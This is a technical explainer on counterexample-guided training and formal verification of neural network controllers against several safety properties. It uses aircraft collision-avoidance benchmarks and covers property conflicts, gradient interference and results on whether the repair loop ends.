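# Training and verifying a neural network controller against several safety properties at once

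## Neural network controllers, safety properties and the train-and-verify loop

A controller is a program that maps measurements of a system to an action, or to advice about an action. A neural network controller uses a neural network for this, a long formula whose constants come from training on examples, so no engineer writes the rules. Such networks are compact and fast, and can replace decision tables that are too big for an aircraft's certified hardware. They are also hard to predict, because training and testing cover only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs a controller can meet in use. An input that lies between two that tested fine may still produce a dangerous output.

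A formal verifier is a program that takes a network and a safety property and either proves the property for every input in a given set or returns an input that violates it. In the train-and-verify loop, the designer trains the network on that input and runs the verifier again, repeating until the verifier finds no violations or the budget runs out. The loop is fairly simple for a single property, but most real controllers have to satisfy several, and a change that fixes one violation can make the network violate another property.

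### Properties and specifications

The controller is usually a ReLU network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer normally omits the ReLU. The network is therefore a piecewise linear function, meaning that the input space is divided into regions and the output is given by a single linear formula within each region.

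A property states what a network's output must be for a given range of inputs. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, write it as an implication, pre(x) ⇒ post(x, y), where x is the input and y = N(x) is the network's output. The precondition and postcondition both consist of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The network has the property if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output fails the postcondition.

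Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, put the same idea in terms of sets. For them a property φ is a pair of an input set X and an output set Y, and a specification Φ is a finite collection of properties:

- N satisfies φ if N(x) lies in Y for all x in X.
- N satisfies Φ if N satisfies every φ in Φ.

A specification is therefore one large "and". Nothing in the definition guarantees that its parts are compatible.

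### The standard test: ACAS Xu and HorizontalCAS

Much of the evidence comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories to the aircraft it protects (the ownship) about a nearby aircraft (the intruder): clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The original logic is a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that an array of 45 prototype networks can replace it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of two of the seven inputs, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (discretized to nine values). The other five inputs are the distance to the intruder ρ, the angle to the intruder θ, the intruder's relative heading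 ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released HorizontalCAS, an open imitation of the ACAS X systems, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because some of the real systems were still unpublished. They held both speeds constant, leaving three inputs, and trained 40 networks.

| | ACAS Xu prototype | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
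| Networks | 45 (5 previous advisories × 9 times) | 40 (5 previous advisories × 8 times) |
| Inputs | 5: ρ, θ, ψ and two speeds | 3: ρ, θ, ψ |
| Hidden layers | 6, with 300 ReLUs in total | 5, with 125 ReLUs in total |
| Output | 5 scores, lowest wins | 5 scores, highest wins |
| Source | Katz and colleagues | Julian and Kochenderfer |

Because the two systems use opposite scoring rules, it is easy to make a mistake when moving a property from one to the other. Both systems remain in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, still includes ACAS Xu, and the tools now decide many of its instances in seconds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses the 40-network HorizontalCAS but sets both aircraft speeds to 200 feet per second, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer set the intruder's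 speed to 185. These networks are very small by current standards, so success on them is weak evidence that the same methods will work on large ones.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. Their property 5 is that when the intruder is close and coming from the left, the advisory must be strong right. In numbers, the precondition is:

- ρ between 250 and 400 feet
- θ between 0.2 and 0.4 radians, or roughly 11 to 23 degrees left of the nose
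- ψ between −π and −π + 0.005 radians, so that the intruder flies almost exactly the opposite way
- ownship speed between 100 and 400 feet per second, intruder speed between 0 and 400

The postcondition is that strong right has the lowest of the five scores. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and closing, with ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ between −0.06 and 0.06, ψ at least 3.10, ownship speed at least 980 and intruder speed at least 960. Its postcondition is only that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. Property 3 therefore allows four advisories where property 5 allows one, which gives training more room.

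No single network has to satisfy more than five of the ten properties. Property 3 applies to 42 of the 45 networks, while property 5 applies only to the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and zero seconds to loss of vertical separation.

The 2017 results also show that a failed property can reflect a problem with the specification rather than the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tried, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 also failed on the one network it was tested on, but that counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the planned remedy was retraining. A train-and-verify loop would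 have retrained in both cases, because it takes the property as given.

### The network alone and the closed loop

All ten properties concern one input and one output of one network, but a collision results from a sequence of inputs and outputs. The closed loop consists of the controller and the system it steers. Each advisory changes the flight path, which changes the next measurement. A closed-loop property describes whole runs, for instance that no run ends in a near midair collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as separation below 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

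They call the ACAS Xu properties "only sanity checks". To prove safety over time, they add a model of how aircraft move. After a strong left advisory, the ownship turns left at 2 to 4 degrees per second, the intruder turns at up to 1 degree per second either way, and geometry gives the possible distances and angles one second later. The calculation deliberately overestimates the range of advisories the networks might give and the range of positions that might follow. If even the overestimate contains no collision, the real system has none either, as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits. They proved their open systems safe under these assumptions.

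The early ACAS Xu networks fared worse. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a closed-loop check that found them unsafe. One encounter it lists uses four different networks within twelve steps, a sequence that no property of a single network covers. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that designers choose input-output properties by hand, whereas a model of the dynamics can show which outputs are actually safe. Another way to obtain a closed-loop proof is to use a certificate, a function whose conditions, once checked, imply that the system is stable or safe.

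### One round of the loop

Zavatteri and colleagues begin with a data set of input-output pairs and train a network N in the ordinary way. They then translate N into logic. Every weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and every ReLU a = max(0, b) becomes

a ≥ 0 and a ≥ b and (a = 0 or a = b).

To this they add the precondition and the negation of the postcondition:

y = N(x) and pre(x) and not post(x, y).

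A solver looks for numbers that make all of this true at once. If none exist, there is no counterexample, so N has the property. If some exist, the x among them is a counterexample.

Their paper includes a network small enough to follow by hand, with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

N(x) = 2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5 max(0, −3x − 7).

The property is that x ≤ 0 implies y ≤ 0, so the solver looks for a counterexample, an x ≤ 0 with N(x) > 0. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives at most four cases, each a linear problem. The term 2x + 8 is positive when x > −4, and −3x − 7 is positive when x < −7/3. Between −4 and −7/3 both ReLUs are on and N(x) = −17x − 41, which is positive when x is below −41/17, or about −2.41. One counterexample is x = −3, where both terms equal 2 and N(−3) = 2 − 2 + 10 = 10.

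The solver has supplied an input and a wrong output, but training needs a correct output. Zavatteri and colleagues keep the input and look for the smallest change s to the output that restores the property. Here they minimise s² subject to 10 + s ≤ 0, which gives s = −10 and the corrected pair (−3, 0). (For a network with several outputs, they minimise the sum of the squared changes.) They want the smallest change because a label far from the original data would reduce accuracy more. They then sample more points around the corrected pair, keep those that satisfy the postcondition, add them and the corrected pair to the training set, and train again.

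The same example shows how little one corrected point can do. The network violates the property at every x below −2.41, but the new pair addresses only x = −3. Left of −4 the formula is N(x) = −15x − 33, so the output keeps growing as x decreases and reaches 117 at x = −10. The new label, 0, is also exactly on the boundary of what the property allows, so a retrained network that outputs 0.01 at x = −3 still fails. Extra samples help correct the rest of the half-line, and a designer could move the label off the boundary by using a slightly stricter postcondition when computing the correction.

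Retraining itself comes in several versions. Zavatteri and colleagues start each round with a new network and random weights, using up to 50 counterexamples from the round before. Muraro, in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis from the University of Padova (2024–2025) that applies the loop to HorizontalCAS, keeps the existing weights and makes just one more pass through the enlarged training set before verifying again. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues do without corrected labels. They continue training from the current weights θ, with a penalty for each counterexample i, and minimise

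f(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −cᵢ(θ)),

where f is the original training loss and cᵢ is the amount by which the network satisfies the property at that counterexample, negative for a violation. The factor μᵢ sets how heavily a violation counts, and the method updates it as training proceeds.

### Verifiers and falsifiers

A verifier is sound if its answers are correct, and complete if it can always reach an answer. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is both. It is complete because it can split the problem into cases, as in the small example. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, only linear problems remain, and a standard method for those is sure to finish. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so a complete verifier may still run out of time. Of the ten properties they tested, property 3 held on all 42 networks it was checked on, property 8 had a counterexample, and the check of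 property 7 hit the time limit.

The soundness proof assumes exact real numbers, but the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected for it, though they concede that this only raises confidence in soundness and does not guarantee it.

An incomplete verifier gives up the guarantee of a definite answer in order to run faster. For example, it may compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, and return "unknown" if those bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

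A falsifier only looks for violations. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues turn a property into a function that is negative exactly where the network violates it, then use a general-purpose optimiser to minimise that function. Any input with a negative value is a counterexample, as valid as one from a verifier. If the optimiser finds none, the network may still violate the property, because the optimiser can miss counterexamples. The function's minimum over the property's input set is the margin, the smallest amount by which the network satisfies the property. The value at any input the falsifier tries is an upper bound on the margin, but a proof needs a lower bound. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues therefore run the falsifier in every round and call the verifier only when the falsifier finds no counterexample. In their experience, they typically need to call the verifier only once.

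### From program synthesis to several properties

The train-and-verify loop is older than its use on neural networks. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, describe a system in which a programmer writes a partial program, the sketch, together with a specification, and a synthesizer fills in the rest. The method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Lecture slides from the University of Washington express the task as ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)), which means finding a program P that behaves correctly on every input x. The loop splits this task between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a P that works on a finite list of inputs. The verifier checks P on all inputs and, if the check fails, adds a new input to the list. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls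 this pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier "admittedly unintuitive", but reports that it works on a wide range of problems, including controller design.

For finite programs, the 2006 synthesizer can in theory complete any sketch. This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, which have real-valued inputs. Zavatteri and colleagues accept that their loop might run forever even when a function with the required property exists.

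Extending the loop to several properties takes only a small change. Muraro runs the verifier once for each property, corrects every counterexample, pools the new training points and retrains, and stops when all the checks pass in the same round. It is much less clear whether this works. Two properties could require different advisories for the same input, and then no network could satisfy both. Even if the properties are compatible, one set of weights has to satisfy them all. The loop may also never end. A proof applies to one exact set of weights, so retraining for one property invalidates the proofs of all the others and could keep replacing one violation with another. Each round takes a training run plus up to one verifier call per property, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds there will be.

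## When several properties can hold in one network, and why retraining for one can break another

A train-and-verify loop can fail to satisfy a whole specification for three reasons:

- No function satisfies every property, because some of them make contradictory demands on the same input.
- Some function satisfies every property, but no network of the chosen size computes one.
- A suitable network of the chosen size exists, but training does not find its weights.

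In each case the designer sees the verifier keep returning counterexamples, but the remedies differ. The designer has to change the specification if the properties contradict each other, and use a larger network if the current one is too small. More or better training helps only when there are weights that satisfy all the properties.

### Contradictory properties

Muraro calls a property realizable if some function, not necessarily a network, gives an allowed output for every input that meets the precondition. The idea extends to a whole specification, which is realizable exactly when every input x has at least one output that satisfies the postconditions of all the properties whose preconditions x meets. A function can then satisfy the specification by returning such an output at each x.

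When the postconditions concern only the output, as they do in ACAS Xu, a designer can check whether the properties are compatible before training anything. For each group of properties whose preconditions can hold together, a solver looks for an output that meets all the postconditions. These problems are small because they don't include the network. Checking the properties in pairs is not enough. Suppose a controller can answer left, straight or right, and three properties over the same inputs each forbid a different answer. Any two are compatible, but all three rule out every answer.

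Muraro avoids contradictions by considering only "independent" properties, meaning that no input meets two of their preconditions at once. This is stricter than necessary, because two properties can apply to the same input if one output satisfies both. ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use as their running example, have the same precondition. One output can easily satisfy both, because property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below 1,500 and property 2 requires only that it not be the worst score.

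Muraro's list also contains overlaps. One property covers distant intruders at bearings from 0.7 radians leftwards, and another covers distant intruders between −1 and 1 radian. An intruder at 0.8 radians and 45,000 feet, flying the opposite way, falls under both. Both properties require the output "clear of conflict", so a network can satisfy both for this intruder.

### Properties that no network of the chosen size can satisfy

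If the preconditions are disjoint and each property is realizable, a suitable function always exists, because one can paste together a separate function for each input set. A network may still be unable to compute it. Weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous, so a ReLU network is too, and its output cannot jump. Consider these two properties:

- if x < 0, then y ≤ 0
- if x ≥ 0, then y ≥ 1

A step function satisfies both properties, but no ReLU network of any size does. As x approaches 0 from the left, the network's output stays at or below 0. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output at 0 is also at most 0, but the second property requires it to be at least 1.

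A gap between the input sets makes the properties compatible, but a narrow gap requires a steep slope. If the second property starts at x = 0.01 instead, the output has to rise by at least 1 over a distance of 0.01, so the slope must be at least 100 somewhere. The network N(x) = 100 max(0, x) achieves this with one ReLU, so the obstacle is the size of the weights, not the number of neurons. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two values, so the slope of a network is at most the product of the factors by which its layers can stretch their inputs. If three layers of weights shared the stretching equally, each would need a factor of at least about 4.6. Many training methods penalise large weights, which discourages such a solution. The steep slope is also undesirable because a measurement error of 0.001 there would shift the output by 0.1.

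Several properties can hold together more easily in a controller that chooses the advisory with the best score. If "left" must have the best score for x < 0 and "right" for x ≥ 0, the difference between the two scores only has to pass through zero at x = 0, so it doesn't need to jump. But the network has to switch exactly at the border, where its margin shrinks to zero.

A network can also be too simple in shape. Take a controller u = ax + b, with one input, one output and two weights, and these properties:

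- A: u ≥ 1 for x in [1, 2]
- B: u ≤ 0 for x in [0, 0.5]
- C: u ≤ 0 for x in [2.5, 3]

The output has to rise and then fall, which a straight line cannot do. Two ReLUs are enough, since u = 2 max(0, x) − 8 max(0, x − 2) − 1 satisfies all three properties. A loop that trained a straight line until it satisfied all three would never finish, however good the optimiser.

It is hard to tell whether suitable weights exist for a deep network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives upper bounds on the difficulty of deciding this when at most k weights may change. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the usual ranking of difficulty. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice withstands every possible challenge. Here the choice is the weights and the challenges are the inputs.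 With real-valued weights, the problem belongs to ∃∀ℝ, which has the same form but uses real numbers and polynomial constraints. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the problem is as hard as these classes allow. Repair tools search for suitable weights without trying to decide whether any exist, so a failed search does not prove that there are none.

Linear models are an exception. Over an input set with flat sides, a linear model's worst violation of a linear property is always at a corner, so constraints at the finitely many corners can replace constraints at infinitely many inputs. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) give all these constraints to a quadratic programming solver at once, and the solver finds the best repaired model whenever a repair exists. They tested this on 100 linear regression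 models from database indexes.

| Repair method | Models meeting the tighter error bound | Models meeting the looser error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (an earlier counterexample-guided method) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair (Bauer-Marquart and colleagues) | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming, all constraints at once | 72% | 97% |

Barring numerical problems, the 28% of models that quadratic programming could not repair at the tighter bound have no solution among linear models. For another 14%, a solution existed but SpecRepair did not find it. These two causes of failure can't be separated this way for deep networks, because no known method always finds a solution when one exists.

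### Repairing one property at a time

Even the straight line u = ax + b can satisfy properties A and B together if C is dropped, but repairing one property at a time can break the other. Start at a = b = 0, where the output is always 0, so B holds exactly and A falls short by 1. A least-change repair moves (a, b) to the nearest point where the property being repaired holds. For A, that point is (0.5, 0.5), which gives u = 1 at x = 1 but u = 0.75 at x = 0.5, so B fails. Repairing B the same way leads to (0.2, −0.1), where u is only 0.1 at x = 1, so A fails again.

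| Round | (a, b) after repairing A | B's excess at x = 0.5 | (a, b) after repairing B | A's shortfall at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.675 | (0.38, −0.19) | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0.785, 0.215) | 0.6075 | (0.542, −0.271) | 0.729 |

Each round removes a tenth of the remaining shortfall, so after n rounds it is 0.9ⁿ. The shortfall approaches zero but never reaches it in exact arithmetic, so a verifier would reject the controller after every round. Solving for both properties together gives (2, −1) immediately. That controller, u = 2x − 1, equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0.5.

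One way to end the alternation is to train for slightly more than the property requires. If every repair of A trains for u ≥ 1.1 while the verifier still checks only u ≥ 1, the value at x = 1 after n rounds is 1.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The alternation ends after 23 rounds, when this value first exceeds 1.

How the extra amount is set affects whether the alternation above ends. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, also push their corrected outputs past the boundary, but they do it by multiplying the smallest sufficient correction by 1 + α for a small α, so the extra amount shrinks along with the violation. With α = 0.1, the alternation, which retrains for one property at a time, would multiply the shortfall by 0.89 each round instead of 0.9, and it would still never end. The shrinking does no harm in their own method, which retrains for all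 the properties together.

Keeping old counterexamples works much better. Boetius and colleagues extend their repair procedure to several properties by verifying each property separately and giving each its own constraints, which stay in force in later rounds. Suppose the first round returns x = 1 as the counterexample to A, and the repair leads to (0.5, 0.5) as before. The second round returns x = 0.5 for B. A least-change repair that respects both points then gives (2, −1), and the loop ends after two repairs.

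### Interference through shared weights

The two properties interfere because they concern different inputs but use the same two weights. The same mechanism operates in larger networks. Write m₁ and m₂ for the margins of two properties, and g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of those margins, that is, the lists of how fast each margin grows as each weight increases. Suppose property 2 fails and training moves the weights by s times g₂, the direction in which m₂ grows fastest. For small s,

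change in m₂ ≈ s (g₂ · g₂) and change in m₁ ≈ s (g₁ · g₂).

The dot product g₂ · g₂ is positive, so property 2 improves. The dot product g₁ · g₂ can have either sign. If it is positive, the step also improves property 1, and if it is zero, the step leaves m₁ unchanged to a first approximation. If it is negative, m₁ shrinks, and property 1 fails once the total decrease exceeds its original margin. A proved property with a large margin can therefore survive many retraining steps that reduce that margin, but one with zero margin fails at the first such step.

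In the worked example, A's margin has the gradient (1, 1) and B's has (−0.5, −1), so their dot product is −1.5. The first repair of A moves the weights by 0.5 times A's gradient, which lowers B's margin by 0.75, the excess shown in the table. B's margin was zero before the repair, so B failed. The factor 0.9 is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they had been at right angles, the factor would have been zero and one round would have been enough.

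Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, have long studied this effect as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on the old ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the same first-order formula for the losses of old tasks. Its method removes from each update the component along stored gradients of those tasks, so any remaining change in their losses is on the order of the squared step size. In the worked example, removing B's direction from A's gradient leaves (0.4, −0.2), and five times that is (2, −1), the joint solution. Some repair methods for verified networks go further and restrict their updates so that proved properties are guaranteed to still hold.

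How often gradients conflict depends on the tasks. In simulated networks of resistors, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) changed a second task in steps from identical to the first to its exact reverse. The gradients became increasingly opposed and forgetting increased, while a compromise task halfway between the two caused much less forgetting. In large language models, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the gradients of old and new material for each weight and found a conflict in 50–75% of the weights. Agreement among the other weights was generally too weak to offset the conflict. These models are much larger than any controller discussed here, so the percentages do not carry over, but the results suggest that having many weights does not by itself prevent conflict between tasks.

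The dot product is only a local guide, as the resistor paper itself warns. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, make the limit precise. They bound the increase in an old task's training loss by two terms. One is minus the sum, over all later steps, of the step size times the dot product of the old and new gradients. The other covers what the first-order formula leaves out. For N steps of constant size c on one later task, it is

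β c² L² N / 2,

where L limits the size of the gradient and β limits how fast the gradient can change. Covering the same distance in twice as many steps of half the size halves this term. Their experiment trained an image classifier on ten tasks in a row. The summed dot products tracked the measured forgetting most closely when the step size kept shrinking from task to task. With constant steps the summed dot products were large and positive, which on the first-order account alone would mean that the old tasks improved.

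This theory gives only limited guarantees for a verified controller, for two reasons. First, it assumes that gradients change smoothly, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Second, it concerns average loss over a set of examples, but a single bad input is enough to violate a property. Retraining can therefore barely raise the average loss on earlier examples and still invalidate the network's proof.

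*Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) attributes forgetting to the missing gradients of old tasks, whose data are no longer available. A train-and-verify loop avoids this problem because each safety property's input set is written down, so the designer can draw new points from it at any time. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), an established method, keeps examples from every old task and, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, alters each update as little as possible so that its dot product with every old task's gradient is at least zero. A variant that needs less computation checks only one gradient, estimated from a mixture of the stored examples. For safety properties, the saving would not be worthwhile, because an update can agree with the average gradient and still hurt one property.

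### From the linear example to deep networks

The straight-line example shows how retraining for one property can break another, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. The settings (a, b) that satisfy a linear property form a convex set, so the straight path between any two of them stays inside the set. This is why alternating repairs keep getting closer to settings that satisfy both properties. In a deep network, the weights that satisfy a property need not form a convex set, so alternating repairs could cycle or settle on weights that still violate one property. The worst inputs in the example also stay fixed at x = 1 and x = 0.5, but in a deep network they can move anywhere in the input set after each update, and the gradient of the margin changes with them.

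Other differences favour the deep network. Its thousands of weights give it far more freedom to change its output in one region without changing it in another. It is also normally retrained on its original data, which helps preserve its existing behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested whether repairing a network for one property can break another, and found that it did in one of two test cases. When they repaired aircraft collision-avoidance networks for three properties, no repair broke another property. The second case was a network with 100 ReLUs that steers a simulated rocket landing on a barge. One property requires the engine angle or the side thrust to be negative when the rocket tilts 6 to 20 degrees one way and certain further conditions hold. The other property covers the mirror-image situation, where one of the two must be positive. Repairing one of these properties occasionally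 caused new violations of the other.

The new violations came from training, not from a conflict between the two rocket properties or too small a network. A fixed action with a positive engine angle and a negative side thrust would satisfy both properties, although it would be very unlikely to land the rocket. The network was large enough, since all 15 repairs, five on each of three unsafe networks, ended with both properties proved.

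Yang and colleagues think distance is the likely explanation, because the aircraft properties concern input regions that lie apart, while the rocket's regions are adjacent and require different actions. This is plausible, but their experiments do not separate distance from other differences between the two cases. All three aircraft properties require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so a correction for one region that also changed the network's output in another would have done little damage. The aircraft retraining also added input-output pairs from regions where the network was already safe. The rocket retraining did not, though it did replay old experience. Any of these differences could account for the result. A better test would vary the distance between two regions while keeping the opposed requirements and the training method the same.

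Another option is to constrain the training itself. In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, Kheterpal and Jeannin worry that a network that has to remain safe at every training step may never get far from its starting point. One of their proposals is an "exploration budget", a set number of training steps during which the network may violate its properties. If it is still unsafe afterwards, training restarts from the last safe weights. The paper describes planned experiments, so it is evidence of the difficulty but not of a solution. Controllers trained together with a certificate can run into a similar conflict between the conditions for stability and those for safety.

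### One query or several

Muraro describes two ways to check a whole specification on the same weights. The first combines everything into a single query, which looks for an input x and output y such that

y = N(x) and [(pre₁(x) and not post₁(x, y)) or (pre₂(x) and not post₂(x, y)) or …].

A solution is a counterexample to at least one property, and the designer gets only this one, however many properties fail.

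The other way is to run a separate query for each property, as Muraro's loop does. This gives one counterexample for each property that fails, and the queries can run in parallel. Muraro prefers this method because it gives more training points per round and so needs fewer rounds of retraining. If five properties fail and each correction fixes only its own property, the single query needs at least five rounds of retraining, while separate queries might need only one.

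Separate queries and a combined query give the same verdict if they finish. If one separate query times out, the others may still have proved their properties, whereas a combined query that times out proves nothing. The combined query also brings the loop closer to the alternation between A and B, because each round corrects only one property. Keeping the old counterexamples guards against this. It also matters with separate queries, because the query for a property that currently holds returns no counterexample, so only the original training data and the points saved from earlier rounds protect that property in that round.

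## What has been proved about whether the loop ends

Keeping old counterexamples ended the loop in the straight-line example, but with a deep network the verifier might return new ones forever, even if retraining fixes every old one. Proving that a loop ends requires a finite set that shrinks with every failed round. This could be the set of inputs that might still be counterexamples, or the set of controllers that are still candidates. For an ordinary neural network both sets are infinite, so the known guarantees apply to simpler models or to loops with extra restrictions.

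### Repair as an optimisation problem

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as robust optimisation, which means looking for the best choice subject to a condition that must hold in infinitely many situations. Let θ be the network's weights and X the property's input set. Let f(θ) be the loss to minimise, for example the training loss or the distance from the original weights. Let c(θ, x) be the amount by which the network satisfies the property at input x, negative for a violation. The repair problem is then

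minimise f(θ) subject to c(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The loop replaces these infinitely many constraints with a growing finite list. After N counterexamples x₁, …, x_N, training solves

minimise f(θ) subject to c(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The verifier then finds the input in X where c is lowest. If c is at least zero there, the loop stops. Otherwise, the loop adds the input to the list. With several properties, the constraints for all of them go into the same list.

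If this loop stops, the final weights satisfy the property everywhere, and no other repair has a lower loss. This is because the final weights have the lowest loss among all weights that satisfy the finite list, and every complete repair satisfies that list. (If training finds only a local minimum, the result is also a local minimum of the full problem.) If no weights satisfy the finite list, then no weights satisfy the whole specification. Both conclusions depend on training solving the finite problem, which gradient training of a deep network may not do.

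Boetius and colleagues then ask whether the loop stops at all, again assuming that training solves each finite problem.

| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear property | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst violation | Always |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear property | Box | Worst violation, at a corner | Always |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Left open |
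| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | Not always |
| Any model | Any | Any violation | Not always |

### Models whose worst inputs are at corners

The proof for linear models again uses the fact that their worst violations are at corners. After each repair, the model satisfies the property at every corner on the list. If the verifier returns one of those corners again, the lowest value of c is at least zero and the loop stops. Every failed round therefore adds a new corner, and there are only finitely many. A box with five inputs has 2⁵ = 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 repairs for one property. With several properties, every failed round adds a new corner for at least one of them, so ten properties over such boxes would need at most 320 repairs.

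A single ReLU neuron is not linear, but its output either never falls or never rises as one input increases and the others stay fixed. One can therefore take any worst input and move each coordinate in turn to a side of the box, in a direction that doesn't increase c, to reach a corner that is just as bad. If the verifier returns such corners, the loop again has finitely many inputs to go through. The proof also covers a single sigmoid neuron, which is a linear classifier.

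With two ReLUs the argument no longer works. The function

max(0, x − b) + max(0, b − x) = |x − b|

is lowest at x = b, which may be anywhere in the interval. If a property requires this output to be at least 0.1, the worst input is b itself whenever b lies in the input set, and retraining that changes b moves it somewhere new. There is no finite list of places where the next counterexample could be.

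### Unbounded and bounded input sets

With an unbounded input set, the loop can run forever even though a repair exists. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that has one weight, w, and two outputs, max(0, −w) and max(0, w − x). The property is that the outputs add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the loss is the first output.

Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is zero. Both outputs are zero for every x ≥ 0, so the verifier can return x = 0. Training could fix this input by raising w to 1, which leaves the loss at zero, or by lowering w to −1, which increases the loss to 1. It therefore raises w. Now every x ≥ 1 is a worst input. If the verifier returns x = 1, training raises w to 2, and the loop can continue this way forever. The weight w = −1 satisfies the property for every x, but each round moves w further from it.

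This example rules out a general guarantee that the loop ends, but it is weak evidence that practical loops fail this way. Boetius and colleagues extend it to an unusual network with two weights, where some runs end and others don't, and to a standard network in which training may change only one weight. In the two-weight example, the region with the worst counterexamples is flat, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient method cannot remove even one of them.

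Controllers normally have bounded inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Counterexamples then can't grow without bound, so the example above doesn't apply. The corner proof doesn't apply either, as the example with two ReLUs shows. Boetius and colleagues therefore left this case open, although it matters most for controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) still cites the Boetius paper for the point that fine-tuning on counterexamples may never end.

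### Which violation the verifier returns

The positive results above assume that the verifier returns the worst violation. Many verifiers stop at the first violation they find, which is enough to refute a property. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers and show that the loop can run forever when it uses them, even for a model with one weight and a bounded input set.

The model's output is t − x, where t is the weight. The property requires the output to be non-negative for every x in [0, 1], so t must be at least 1. The loss is |t|, so training picks the smallest t that satisfies the constraints so far. Suppose that in round N the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Training then sets t to that value, so the next input in the sequence is a counterexample.

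| Round N | Counterexample returned | t after repair | Worst remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 5/12 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 25/51 | 0.490 | 0.510 |

The weight never passes 1/2, so the worst violation stays above 1/2 and the loop does not approach a solution. If the verifier instead returns the worst violation, it gives x = 1 in the first round, training sets t = 1, and the loop ends after one repair.

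A real verifier is very unlikely to return this sequence. If it instead picks a violation at random from the interval between t and 1, the remaining gap halves on average in every round and averages about 0.001 after ten rounds. But in exact arithmetic the gap almost surely never reaches zero, so the verifier would keep rejecting the model. Boetius and colleagues did not see this problem in their experiments on real networks, where early-exit verifiers usually made repair faster.

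In this example, training for a small margin ensures that the loop ends. If training must achieve t − x ≥ 0.1 at every counterexample, each repair raises t by more than 0.1, so there can be at most ten repairs, whichever violations the verifier returns.

The same idea guarantees that the loop ends for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, under some strong assumptions. Suppose that after each retraining the network satisfies the property by at least δ at every saved counterexample, and that c never changes by more than L per unit change in the input. Then the network also satisfies the property at every input within δ/L of a saved counterexample. Any new counterexample must therefore be more than δ/L from all the old ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. With several properties, one can count the points for each property separately.

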